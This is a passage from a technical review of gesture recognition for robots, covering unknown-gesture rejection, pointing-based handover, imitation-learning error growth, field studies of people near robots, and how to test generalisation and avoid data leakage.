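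Engineers still have to choose τ without examples of every possible unknown input. In the vein study, researchers treated some known people as strangers and picked the threshold that best separated them from the enrolled people. For a greeter robot, an engineer could train the classifier on six of the seven gestures, measure how often the robot acts on the one left out, and repeat this for each gesture. Fu and colleagues had suitable recordings for such a test, because they ran the original seven-gesture classifier on clips of three gestures it had never learned. They don't report how often its confidence exceeded 0.7 on those clips.

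The hardest inputs to reject are those that resemble a known class, as a head scratch resembles "phone call". Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied this problem with images of birds, aircraft and other objects. Methods that use a single score and threshold often accepted near matches with high confidence, and a stronger image encoder could make the problem worse.

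Other evidence suggests that a better classifier can also be better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (2026), which identifies people from the joints of their hands, the method that handled strangers best was also the most accurate at identifying known people. The two findings are compatible, because strangers' hands may be easier to separate than two similar species of bird. For gestures, whether a more accurate classifier is also better at rejecting probably depends on how closely people's ordinary movements resemble the commands, so designers would need to test rejection separately from accuracy.

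### Expanding from seven gestures to ten

A robot can also learn gestures outside its trained set. Fu and colleagues added "thumbs up", "handshake" and "salute" using recordings that their uncertainty score had selected. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, divided the recordings into 271 clips of single actions. The team discarded the 200 clips shorter than three seconds, checked the model's labels for the other 71, and removed the four clips with wrong labels. They then retrained the classifier on the remaining 67 clips and the original data, so that it would still recognise the first seven gestures.

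| Test on five new people | Original classifier | Expanded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All ten gestures | 64.6% | 87.9% |
| Original seven | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Three new gestures | Could not output them | 67.6% |

Part of the 23-point overall gain comes from letting the classifier output the new gestures. The original classifier could not, so it got all of them wrong, and they made up about a third of the test. A classifier that could tell when a gesture was new, but guessed at random which of the three it was, would have gained about 11 points.

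The 67.6% accuracy on new gestures is more informative than the overall gain, but less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 99 clips, in which 23 of the 34 clips of new gestures were classified correctly. With so few clips, the true accuracy on new gestures could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Accuracy on the original gestures stayed at 98.5%, which is encouraging because a robot that learned new gestures but forgot "stop" would be more dangerous than before.

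The classifier did much better on the new gestures in the live trial, where it recognised 44 of 45. Fu and colleagues explain that people in the live trial made one gesture at a time, while the recorded test included harder clips of continuous movement. Daily use is probably closer to continuous movement, so the live result may overstate how well the classifier would do in daily use.

The robot saves only clips that its classifier labels with low confidence, so it can't learn from an unknown gesture that the classifier labels as a known one with high confidence. Saving a few clips at random as well would reveal some of these errors.

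### General pretrained models instead of a fixed list

A model trained on millions of videos might recognise a new gesture from a written description alone. Käs and colleagues tested this with Gemini Flash 2.0 in the comparison described earlier, which used NUGGET's recordings of 13 people in 15 indoor and outdoor settings. Their skeleton classifier was HD-GCN, and their image encoder was V-JEPA, with a small classifier trained on top. The F1 scores in the table give each class equal weight.

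| Method | Trained on NUGGET | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-GCN | Yes | 94.4% | 93.0% |
| V-JEPA with a trained classifier | Only the classifier | 90.1% | 86.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | No | 42.1% | 28.0% |

Based on the published counts, 984 of the 1,766 test clips appear to belong to "Other". If so, a program that always answered "Other" would be right 56% of the time, more often than Gemini was. Gemini labelled only about 40% of the "Other" clips correctly, so it mistook most ordinary movements for commands. It also missed 90% of the "left" clips and never recognised "pick up", but it always recognised "follow me". The right answer was among its top three choices 79.2% of the time.

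The comparison doesn't show how well the trained methods handle new people or places. Käs and colleagues report how many clips they used for training and testing, but not whether any person or setting appeared only in the test. The 11,569 four-second clips come from one hour of recordings, which would make only 900 clips without overlap. Frames that show several people could explain some of the extra clips, but many clips must still share frames. If the team split the clips at random, the training data contained near-copies of test clips. This would have helped HD-GCN and V-JEPA but not Gemini, so the true gap between Gemini and the trained methods may be smaller.

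Käs and colleagues tested HD-GCN on new people using a different dataset of four traffic-control gestures performed by five people. It scored 93.0%, so the skeleton method's success doesn't depend entirely on familiar people. They report no such test for V-JEPA.

Several 2026 studies tested newer models on related tasks. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Javorek, Honzík and colleagues, 2026) used videos of 300 American Sign Language signs, and *CNSL-bench* (2026) covers Chinese National Sign Language. Hegde and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 on their clips of people talking. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with multiple-choice questions about the movements of a person wearing a camera.

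| Task | Source | Best general model tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of 300 signs | Javorek and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24.4% | Trained classifier, 90.0% |
| Understand signs on video | *CNSL-bench* | GPT-5, 56.7% | People, about 97% |
| Separate meaningful gestures from other movements | Hegde and colleagues | Gemini 3.5, 67.3% | Trained classifier, 75.8% |
| Match a gesture to one of 100 words | Hegde and colleagues | Gemini 3.5, 14.0% | Trained classifier, 18.4% |
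| Answer questions about body movement | Tashkovska and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, 50.0% | People, 68.5% |

General models still trailed the comparison in every row, but the gap was much smaller for gestures made during speech than for signs. These results show that the 42.1% is out of date, but they can't replace it because none of the tasks involves robot commands seen from a robot's camera. On the 300 signs, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model from the NUGGET test, scored 2.7%, about a ninth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the list of possible signs raised its score to 32.3%. Javorek and colleagues caution that the companies' training data may have included the test videos.

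The result closest to a robot's task comes from the greeter-robot project, where 67 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71 labels were correct. The model labelled clips that the robot's own camera had recorded when the robot's classifier was uncertain. However, the team had removed the short clips, and a salute or a handshake is probably easier to name than NUGGET's "pick up".

The models in the sign-language test were also far too slow to respond to a gesture like "stop". Gemini 2.5 Pro took 10 to 13 seconds per clip, and GPT-5 took about a minute. Fu and colleagues avoid this delay by using a large model only to label recordings afterwards, while a small classifier on the robot responds to people.

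Some kinds of training can help a general model without limiting it to a fixed list of gestures. *HandVQA* (2026) trained two vision-language models on questions about the positions of hand joints, then tested them on photographs of gestures they hadn't trained on. Both improved substantially, scoring 69.6% and 82.2%.

A model that recognises a gesture still has to work out what the person means. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined 600 photographs of six hand gestures with descriptions of eight situations, such as a factory floor with a moving robot arm. Models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, including an immediate stop, a call for help and checking with a person. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common correct response for each situation, without looking at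 the photograph, would have scored 58.3%.

Telling the models which gesture they were looking at raised their scores by at most 3.2 points, so recognition wasn't the main problem. The models also rarely detected that information was missing. When the description gave no details of the situation, checking with a person was the right response to five of the six gestures, but no model scored above 34%. Four of the five models almost never chose to check in any situation.

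Newer models may do better, and some of the correct answers are debatable. Kim and colleagues agreed on the answers among themselves, and they counted a "call me" hand sign beside a hospital bed as a request for help. They also deliberately left the meanings of the gestures out of the descriptions. A robot's designers could include them, for example by stating that two raised hands mean "I need help" in a particular crew.

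## From a recognised gesture to the robot's action

A robot can recognise a gesture correctly and still respond incorrectly. The greeter robot mostly failed by doing nothing, because its confidence was below the threshold. A robot that fetches objects or drives past people can fail in more ways, such as reaching for the wrong object or moving before the person has pointed. Each mistake can leave it in a position its training data never covered.

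### Which object the finger means

Liu and colleagues, who built the pointing system GIVE, measured the difference between recognising a gesture and identifying the object it refers to. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash camera images of a person gesturing near a peach, a mango and a carrot. In 20 trials, the model described the gesture correctly 75% of the time but identified the intended object only 40% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With the hand skeleton and the pointing ray drawn on the images, it identified the object 90% of the time, while its accuracy at describing the gesture rose only to 80%.

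Combining GIVE's two equations for the ray, which stretch the index finger by a factor K, gives the position of the ray's end:

tip′ = base + K(mid − base) + K(tip − mid) = base + K(tip − base)

The middle joint cancels out, so the end of the ray depends only on where the pose estimator puts the base and tip of the finger. Suppose K is 8 and the finger spans 40 pixels in the image. The ray then ends 320 pixels from the base, and a 3-pixel error in the fingertip's position moves the end of the ray by 24 pixels.

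The fixed factor causes trouble when the hand is far away. If the person steps back until the hand is twice as far from the camera, the finger spans 20 pixels and the ray only 160. The ray no longer reaches an object 250 pixels away, as it did before, so the policy has to work out where the line would continue. The same sideways error of 3 pixels also turns the ray by about 9 degrees instead of 4. Raising K would lengthen the ray but not correct its direction.

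A flat image also leaves out depth. A cup near the camera and a plate behind it can lie on the same line in the image even though the finger points at only one of them. Liu and colleagues describe cases where the hand was very far from the table and the ray ended up between objects, and the robot then sometimes chose the wrong object or missed its grasp. They suggest adapting the ray to the depth of the scene. However, the ray doesn't have to touch the object, because the policy can tolerate some error in the ray's direction.

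### The two-stage handover

GIVE's task has two stages. In the first, the person points at an object, and the robot has to pick it up and hold still. In the second, the person moves their hand and opens the palm, and the robot has to bring the object above the palm and let go.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0.5 on 270 demonstrations that operators recorded by controlling the robot remotely. They split each demonstration into its two stages and gave each stage its own instruction, such as "pick up the target object and wait". The instructions never name the object, because Gemini might identify the wrong object and because two identical peaches would have the same name.

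The team then added GIVE's parts one at a time. The table shows the share of 30 trials in which the robot reached each step.

| Added to the policy's input | Moved to the right object | Grasped it | Responded to the open palm | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Hand skeleton | 57% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Skeleton and ray | 70% | 60% | 23% | 20% |
| Skeleton, ray and Gemini's descriptions | 87% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

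The ray helped the robot find and grasp the object but did little to help it recognise when to hand the object over. With only the skeleton and ray, the robot responded to the open palm in seven of the 18 trials in which it had grasped the object. With Gemini's descriptions as well, it responded in all 24 such trials.

These descriptions slow the robot down. After the hand pauses for one second, Gemini takes 4.7 seconds, and the policy needs 3.4 seconds to compute a series of movements. If these steps run one after another, the person waits about nine seconds before the arm starts to move. That may be acceptable for fetching a peach but not for a command to stop. Liu and colleagues note that GIVE consults Gemini only once per stage, so these calls don't interrupt the arm once it is moving. They don't test what happens when someone changes their mind halfway through.

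Without GIVE's additions, the policy moved towards the right object in 4 of 10 trials with a person from the training data, and in 1 of 10 and 0 of 10 with two new people. With them, it did so in 8 of 10 trials with the familiar person, and in 8 of 10 and 6 of 10 with the new ones. The skeleton and ray look much the same whoever is pointing, so the policy probably depended less on the person's clothes and build with GIVE than without it.

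This test covers only identification. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the robot grasped the object, waited or completed the handover with the new people. Ten trials per person are also too few to show whether the fall from 8 to 6 reflects a real difference.

In new layouts of the objects, GIVE identified and grasped the right one in 40 of 45 trials, compared with 19 of 45 for the policy without its additions. In the main test, the policy without the additions grasped the right object in only 2 of 30 trials. Both its performance and the size of GIVE's advantage therefore depend heavily on the test conditions.

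### Learning to wait

Demonstrations can teach a robot to act too early. Suppose an operator knows that the person is about to point at the third container and starts moving the robot's arm a second before the gesture. The recording then shows the arm moving towards the third container while the person's hands are still lowered. A policy trained on such recordings learns to move without a gesture. It also can't learn from those images how to choose the container, because the operator chose it before seeing the gesture.

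In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and the rules they adopted to prevent it. Their dataset contains 10,563 recordings (164 hours) of a two-armed robot working with or beside a person. In a third of its 60 tasks, the person directs the robot, for example by pointing at a container for a bread roll.

The team required each operator to act only after seeing the partner act, and banned any signal between the two that the recordings didn't capture. So when an operator waited for the pointing hand, the hand was visible in the recording before the arm moved.

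This alone was not enough. In early recordings, the person always pointed immediately after the robot received its written instruction, so the robot's movement could be predicted from the instruction alone. The trained policy therefore began to move before the gesture appeared.

Song and colleagues therefore varied the delay before the person pointed. For the bread task, the delay was 0, 1–5, 5–10, 10–20 or 20–30 seconds, with equal numbers of recordings for each range. It averaged about ten seconds. At ten images a second, this adds about 100 images per recording in which the person has not yet pointed and the robot should stay still. With the resulting policy, the robot waited for gestures that came up to four minutes late, far longer than any delay in the training data.

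The policy also learned to wait when it shouldn't. It never started the bread task when no person was present, even though the written instruction was complete. Adding recordings made without a person fixed this and also raised the success rate when a person was there.

HABIT is better evidence about timing than about pointing, because the written instruction also named the target, as in "place the bread in the third container from the left". A policy could take the target from the words and use the gesture only as a signal to start. In a task where the person pointed at a donut, training with a person present gave no clear advantage over training on recordings of the robot alone. Song and colleagues explain that the instruction was sufficient.

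Training with a person helped in the bread task. The team attributes this to the pointing hand, which gives the robot a visual cue when it has to choose a container. But the person in the camera images was also new to the policy trained without people, which could have disrupted it. Leaving the target out of the instruction, or having the person point somewhere else, would distinguish between these explanations.

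The robot's cameras may also limit what the policy can learn from pointing. Song and colleagues note that these cameras often don't show exactly what a person is pointing at. The team also recorded the scene from a camera on the person's head but didn't use those images to train the policies.

### New clothes, bodies and backgrounds

Song and colleagues tested the trained policies under several new conditions, with 20 trials for each task and condition. The table shows success rates for π0.5.

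| What changed | Task | Familiar condition | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing colour | Average of six tasks | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| Person and body outline | Average of six tasks | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| Background | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |
| Background | Putting bread in a container | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |

The usual person wore two colours absent from the training data to test the effect of clothing. Two new people replaced the usual one to test the effect of body outline. Of the three people, one was 162 cm tall and weighed 57 kg, another was 180 cm and 77 kg, and the third was 170 cm and 120 kg.

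Most of the additional failures were errors in handling objects, such as a slipped grasp. In the pointing tasks, however, the robot failed to follow the gesture more often when the person had a different outline. It chose the wrong container or donut, although the written instruction still named the right one. This suggests that the policy at least partly uses the person's body to choose a target.

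Body outline may not be the only cause, because a new person also points differently. Having the same people point with and without padded clothing would better isolate the effect of outline. Faces probably matter little, since policies trained on recordings with blurred faces succeeded about as often as those trained on the originals.

The unchanged 65% with a new background comes from sorting waste, where the robot works beside a person and has no gesture to follow. The bread task involves pointing, and its fall from 70% to 65% is a difference of one trial. For both tasks, the team put a nature scene around the workspace but kept the same table. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this tests sensitivity to the background, not performance in a new place. The bread result is also weak evidence that the robot can follow pointing against a new background, because the instruction specified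 the target.

The two-person test also involved no gestures. Two people took turns sorting waste, and the robot avoided a collision in 44 of the 46 cases in which an arm got in its way. Both collisions happened when both people moved at the same time. Nobody tested what the robot would do if the two people pointed at different containers.

### How small errors build up

A policy that copies demonstrations learns from situations a skilled operator created, but it encounters different ones when it controls the robot itself. If the robot reaches slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the gripper where the operator never put it, and the policy may then make a larger error. The robot's own movement has caused a distribution shift, even though the room and the person have not changed.

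Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the expected total cost when the learned policy π controls the robot for T steps, and J(π*) is the cost when the expert does. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the additional cost is at most

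T²ε = 100² × 0.001 = 10

A policy that disagrees with the expert once in every 1,000 demonstration steps could make ten more wrong steps than the expert in a 100-step task. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be the task length times the error rate (Tε), or 0.1.

The limit of 10 is reached when the only errors come on the first step and make all 100 steps wrong. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of an error on the first step and no chance of a new error afterwards, so the expected number of wrong steps is 10% of 100, or 10. A pointing task can resemble this case, because the robot chooses an object early and may spend the rest of the task reaching for the wrong one.

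The result gives a limit, and many tasks will stay below it. Ross and colleagues mention a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction depends on the one before. Its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 4.7 for the same ε and T. That is less than half the limit, but still 47 times the number expected if errors had no effect on later steps.

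The calculation also assumes that the error rate, ε, stays the same as in the expert's situations. New people or places can raise it before the robot has made any mistake of its own. At ε = 0.01, the limit for 100 steps is 100, the highest cost possible, so the result no longer guarantees anything.

Errors do less damage when the robot can recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If ε is the error rate in the situations the learned policy itself creates, the additional cost is at most uTε. With u = 3 and the original values of ε and T, this bound is 0.3.

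Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to lower the error rate in those situations. The learned policy controls the robot, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and engineers retrain the policy on both the old and new data. For a gesture-following robot, this would mean asking people to gesture at a robot that still makes mistakes, because their reactions are part of the situations it has to learn to handle.

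### Why robot arms are a harder case

The T²ε result suits a robot that chooses from a short list of actions, such as "approach" and "halt". A robot arm chooses positions or speeds from a continuous range, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly. If every tiny difference counts as a disagreement, ε is close to 1 and the limit is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some systems with continuous actions, a learned policy's error during use exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if small disturbances would die out by themselves, provided that the expert and the learned policy both respond smoothly and without randomness. The demonstrations in the proof fit two different systems, so the policy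 can't tell which one it is controlling, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built to be difficult. Simple copying accumulated large errors, while a diffusion policy, which generates its actions by gradually removing random noise, did better. The error fell further when the policy predicted several actions and carried them all out before taking a new observation. They also proved that simple copying can work well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

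A robot that carries out several actions before checking its camera again cannot respond to a gesture the person makes in the meantime. Song and colleagues had π0.5 predict ten actions at a time, but the robot carried out only the first four before checking the camera again. At ten actions a second, it went 0.4 seconds between checks instead of a full second. In GIVE, a series of movements took 3.2 seconds.

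### Hand movements as continuous commands

*Learn from Human Teams* (Chen, Shek and Liu, 2021) describes a system in which a robot arm moves and turns a workpiece as the user moves one hand. The system's policy converts the changing positions of the hand's joints directly into velocities, without classifying gestures. Users choose their own movements for each command.

The policy uses its previous command as an input when choosing the next one, so errors can build up. During training, the team replaced some of these inputs with the correct commands from the recordings. One version received the correct command 90% of the time throughout training and had a test error (the mean squared difference from the recorded movement) of 8.92. In the main version, this share started at 90% and gradually fell, which gave the policy practice with its own mistakes, and the test error was 1.40.

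These figures and the system's noise tests both come from recordings in which a user gestured while another person, playing the robot, moved a paper box. For the noise tests, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the recorded hand movements and calculated what the policy would have done. The main version's error rose from 1.40 to 2.28, and a competing method's rose from 1.66 to 4.84.

The tests show that the policy can smooth out noisy input, but not how an arm and its user would respond to each other. A user who sees the arm drift would normally move their hand to correct it, but recorded hand movements don't change in response to the arm. The noise was also simpler than the long-lasting errors that real pose estimators make.

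The physical trial took place without added noise. Eleven people, five of them new to the task, used a Kinova arm to inspect all sides of a piece of metal. They found gestures easier to understand than a joystick and needed less trial and error, but the task took 1.89 times as long on average with gestures.

One reason was that the arm lagged roughly a second behind the hand. Hand detection took about 0.26 seconds. For safety, the team averaged the last second of predictions, which added about 0.45 seconds, and sent the arm a new command only every half-second. The person who moved the box in the training recordings had no such delay, so the users had to adapt to behaviour that the recordings didn't contain. They also had to ask an operator to pause the arm whenever they wanted to reposition their hand.

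### Steering a robot around a person

*Gesture2Path* (Cuan, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested gestures on a wheeled robot that crossed a large atrium while a person stood in the middle. The person could signal the robot to pass on the left or right, follow them, or drive in a circle before passing.

A neural network takes ten recent camera images, along with a map of nearby obstacles from a laser scanner, and predicts the robot's next ten changes in position. Adding these changes gives a target point:

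target = current position + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀

A separate controller steers towards this point while avoiding obstacles, and the network supplies a new target about once a second. If each δ is 5 cm too far left, the target is 50 cm too far left. The controller can still keep the robot from hitting the person, but it can't detect that the robot is passing on the wrong side.

Cuan and colleagues recorded 277 demonstrations and used them to train three networks, one for circling, one for following, and one for both left and right. Every demonstration for the circling network showed the robot driving in a circle, so the network could have learned to circle near any person, whatever the person was doing. They describe no trials in which the person made a different gesture or none. Only the left-and-right network had to distinguish between gestures, and it performed worse than the other two despite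 being trained on 207 of the 277 demonstrations.

The user study used a physical robot, but in the atrium where the team had recorded the training data. All 12 participants already used the robot in their work, and all were right-handed. They rated the robot's responses as more correct with the network than without it. Without the network, the same controller can't detect gestures and tends to pass obstacles on the right. Cuan and colleagues call this difference in ratings statistically significant, but the reported p-value of 0.059 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they combined the answers to all four questions, the difference was significant for every gesture.

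Participants rated the controller without gestures slightly higher for keeping a safe distance, but the difference wasn't significant. The robot also took longer when it followed the gesture, averaging 56 seconds to circle and cross the room, compared with 35 seconds when it ignored the gesture.

### How people behave outside the laboratory

Most of the robots in this section worked with people who had agreed to make set gestures at set times. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. The study shows what people do near a robot that makes mistakes, but not how well a robot follows gestures, because people ordered on a touch screen.

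Stiber and colleagues analysed 39 orders involving 49 people. The robot made 43 errors, some of which the team had programmed in advance, and people visibly reacted to 42 of them. They smiled after 60% of the errors, leaned in after 47% and gestured with their hands after 30%. Someone physically helped the robot after 44% of the errors.

When the robot made more than one error in an order, people physically helped in 69% of cases, and in 46% they lost interest and looked at their phones or walked away. Helping sometimes caused new errors. The robot couldn't detect the help, and people didn't always realise they had done something wrong, so they blamed the robot. A gesture-following robot could face the same problem if someone moved the object they had just pointed at.

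This robot's errors also built up. After it dropped a coffee capsule, it went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed plain water. People often reacted again at each stage, and their comments became more specific. They first reacted to an error after 19 seconds on average, with wide variation, so an annoyed gesture may not be a response to the robot's latest movement.

Many hand movements had nothing to do with errors. People gestured when nothing had gone wrong in 38% of the interactions, recorded the robot on their phones in 44%, and used their phones for other things in 38%. Holding a phone keeps one hand busy and can hide the face. One returning visitor gave a thumbs up when the robot completed a step it had failed before. A robot with "thumbs up" in its vocabulary, such as the expanded greeter robot, might treat this gesture as a command.

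A third of the orders came from groups of two to seven people, who spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, compared with three for people on their own. Group members talked to each other and about the robot, and much of what they said was irrelevant to it. Each member could also set off reactions in the others. These interactions differ greatly from the HABIT recordings, in which one person works with one robot.

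People's behaviour also changed with experience. Of the seven who came back, five stopped recording the robot and three became less attentive, for example by walking away while it worked. A robot that relies on gestures would have to work even when its users aren't watching. Seven people are too few for precise percentages, but a study with one session per person couldn't have detected the change.

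Since people react to nearly every error, a robot might use their reactions to notice when it has misread a gesture. Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions in HRI*, found that detecting failures this way is difficult with new people. They filmed the faces of 29 people online and 30 in a laboratory as they watched videos, some of which showed a person or robot failing. For each group, they trained a separate network to tell from a single image whether the person had just seen a failure.

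| Training group | Random split | New people, same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 99.5% | 48.1% | 44.2% |
| Laboratory | 99.1% | 54.7% | 54.8% |

The networks in the "random split" and "other group" columns trained on images from everyone in their own group. The random split put near-identical images of the same faces in both the training and test sets, which helps to explain the scores of 99%. About 58% of the images came from videos without a failure, so a program that always predicted "no failure" would have beaten every score in the last two columns.

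The task may also have been harder than recognising reactions to a robot in the same room. Parreira and colleagues labelled each image only by the video the person was watching, so some images labelled as reactions to failure may show a blank face.

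## How to measure generalisation

The networks trained to detect signs of failure in people's faces scored 99% on a random split and about 50% on new people. Both figures can be correct because they measure accuracy under different conditions. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of what the test data had in common with the training data.

### Five tests and the claims they support

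| Test | What is new | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the individual recordings | The classifier recognises more recordings of the same people in the same places |
| Held-out person | The people | It works for similar people in the places already recorded |
| Held-out place | The location, and often the light | It works in similar places, though perhaps only for familiar people |
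| Held-out dataset | Usually the people, places, camera and instructions, all at once | It recognises the same gestures as another team recorded them |
| Live trial with new people in a new place | All of these, plus people's reactions to the robot | The whole robot responds correctly to similar people at similar sites |

A random split is a useful first check because a classifier that fails on familiar people and places hasn't learned the gestures. Only a live trial tests the whole system, from the camera to the robot's movement.

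Passing one of the later tests doesn't make the earlier ones unnecessary. For example, a held-out-place test often uses people from the training data, so it gives little evidence about how the robot would respond to strangers. Testing a new person and a new place together uses up a lot of data. If ten people each gesture in five places, the team has 50 sets of recordings. Holding out one person and one place leaves 36 sets for training and only one set that is new in both respects. The other 13 share either the person or the place with the test set, so the team can't train on them.

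The number of people or places held out of training also limits how much a test can show about generalisation. FR-GESTURE's held-out-person test used only one person, and each CADDY network trained at a single location was tested on only two new locations.

### How test data leak into training

Leakage happens when training gives a model information about the test data that it wouldn't have in real use. Varga (2026) describes a likely case in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*. In 2021, Liu and Szirányi reported more than 99% accuracy for a system that recognises ten rescue gestures from a drone. Their data came from six people, and they tested on a random 10% of it. One person out of six is 17%, so they can't have split the data by person.

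Splitting video frames at random makes the test especially easy, because at 30 frames a second a raised hand barely moves from one frame to the next. If each frame has a 10% chance of being put in the test set, only 1% of test frames will have both neighbours there too (0.1 × 0.1). The other 99% will have a near-copy in the training data.

Varga also notes that test accuracy was slightly higher than training accuracy, and that three chatbots called the learning curves suspicious. This is weaker evidence, because software often averages training accuracy over a period when the network is still improving, which can put it below test accuracy without any leakage. The split alone shows that the test couldn't measure performance on new people, but not how far accuracy would have fallen.

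Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026), in *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, tested a system that recognises three gestures from muscle signals. They cut the recordings into 0.6-second windows, each overlapping the next by 0.2 seconds. Leave-one-subject-out testing gave an accuracy of 80.2%, and splitting the windows at random overstated this by 7.7 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because a random split puts the same people in the training and test sets, and part because overlapping windows contain some of the same signal.

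Paired images, such as those in CADDY and FR-GESTURE, and mirrored or brightened copies of one picture can leak in the same way. To prevent this, engineers should assign each person's data to only one of the training, validation or test sets before they extract any frames, windows or copies. To test on held-out places, they should do the same with each location's data.

Choosing a system's settings can also leak information from the test data. If a team picks the confidence threshold that works best on the test participants, their results are no longer a fair test of how the system performs with new people. Shinde and colleagues chose their threshold using a separate group of participants.

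### Testing on another team's dataset

A cross-dataset matrix shows how well models trained on each of several datasets perform on all the others. *HaGRIDv2* (Nuzhdin, Nagaev and colleagues, 2024) includes one for three collections of hand-gesture images. The paper's own collection has more than a million images of 65,977 people, most of them at home. The other two, OUHANDS and HANDS, show 23 and five people respectively.

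The team trained the same type of detector on each dataset. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds each hand, draws an accurate box around it and identifies the gesture correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on OUHANDS | Tested on HANDS | Tested on HaGRIDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUHANDS | 65 | 0.07 | 4.25 |
| HANDS | 0.0 | 65.4 | 7 |
| HaGRIDv2 | 67 | 66.3 | 88.1 |

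The detectors trained on the two small datasets look usable on their own test images but fail almost completely on images from other datasets. The HANDS detector scored zero on OUHANDS, so it probably found hardly any of the hands, perhaps because those images show them close up.

A generalisation gap can partly reflect differences between the test sets, as the HaGRIDv2 row suggests. The detector scores 21 points lower on OUHANDS than on its own test images, but it still scores slightly higher on OUHANDS than the detector trained on that dataset. Much of the gap may therefore exist because OUHANDS is harder or has less consistent labels.

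Nuzhdin and colleagues also give row averages of 23.1, 24.1 and 73.8. They say these leave out the familiar scores on the diagonal, but the numbers match only if the diagonal is included. Without it, the averages are 2.2, 3.5 and 66.7, which makes HaGRIDv2's advantage larger. The matrix can't show whether that advantage comes from more people, more rooms or more images.

The three datasets also share only five gestures ("fist", "one", "palm", "peace" and "three"), so the comparison leaves out 28 of HaGRIDv2's 33. This makes the task easier, because a detector can't confuse a palm with a gesture that has been left out. For whole-image classification, the team found too little overlap to make a matrix.

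Matching gestures by name would add classes, but the same name can refer to different movements. Gestures matched by shape can also have different meanings, as in NUGGET and FR-GESTURE.

A third option is to ignore the gesture and test only whether the detector finds hands. Nuzhdin and colleagues did this by training a detector on each of five datasets and testing it on the others. The HaGRIDv2 detector had the highest average, 44.7, but one of its test datasets was the original HaGRID, which is part of HaGRIDv2. The detector trained on Human-Parts, a dataset of people in everyday poses, came second. On the two datasets unrelated to either, the HaGRIDv2 detector averaged 28 and the Human-Parts detector averaged 29.

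### Measures for a robot that acts

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Worst-condition accuracy | The lowest accuracy in any tested condition |
| False activations per hour | Actions that nobody commanded, divided by the hours without commands |
| Missed commands | Commands that produced no response, divided by all commands |
| Accuracy when the robot acts | Correct actions divided by all actions, in trials with a command |

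Overall accuracy can hide a dangerous error. Suppose two robots each face 1,000 trials, 100 for each of ten gestures, and each makes 30 errors, so both are 97% accurate. The first robot's only errors are confusing "thumbs up" with "salute". The second mistakes "stop" for "come" all 30 times, so it drives towards the person in 30% of the trials where it is told to stop. A table showing which gestures each robot mistook for which others would reveal the difference.

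Accuracy measured only when the robot acts can also mislead, because a robot can raise it by acting less often. Shinde and colleagues added a confidence threshold and a vote over successive windows to their prosthetic arm. The share of windows that triggered a wrong command fell from 19.8% to 5.0%, but the system rejected 18.4% of windows. If the 5.0% and 18.4% are both shares of all windows, accuracy when the system acts rose from 80% to 94%, while the share of windows with a correct command fell from 80% to 77%.

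The changes also raised the typical delay from 0.60 to 1.95 seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel almost two metres during the delay instead of 60 centimetres, so a test of "stop" should also record how far the robot goes before it halts.

False activations depend on what people do while they aren't giving commands. The original HaGRID represents "no gesture" mostly with hands hanging at rest. HaGRIDv2 adds hands near the face, hands holding cups and hands that move during conversation. The detector trained on HaGRIDv2 produced a sixth as many false detections on test images of such hands. Those images resemble its training data, so the improvement could be smaller in a warehouse.

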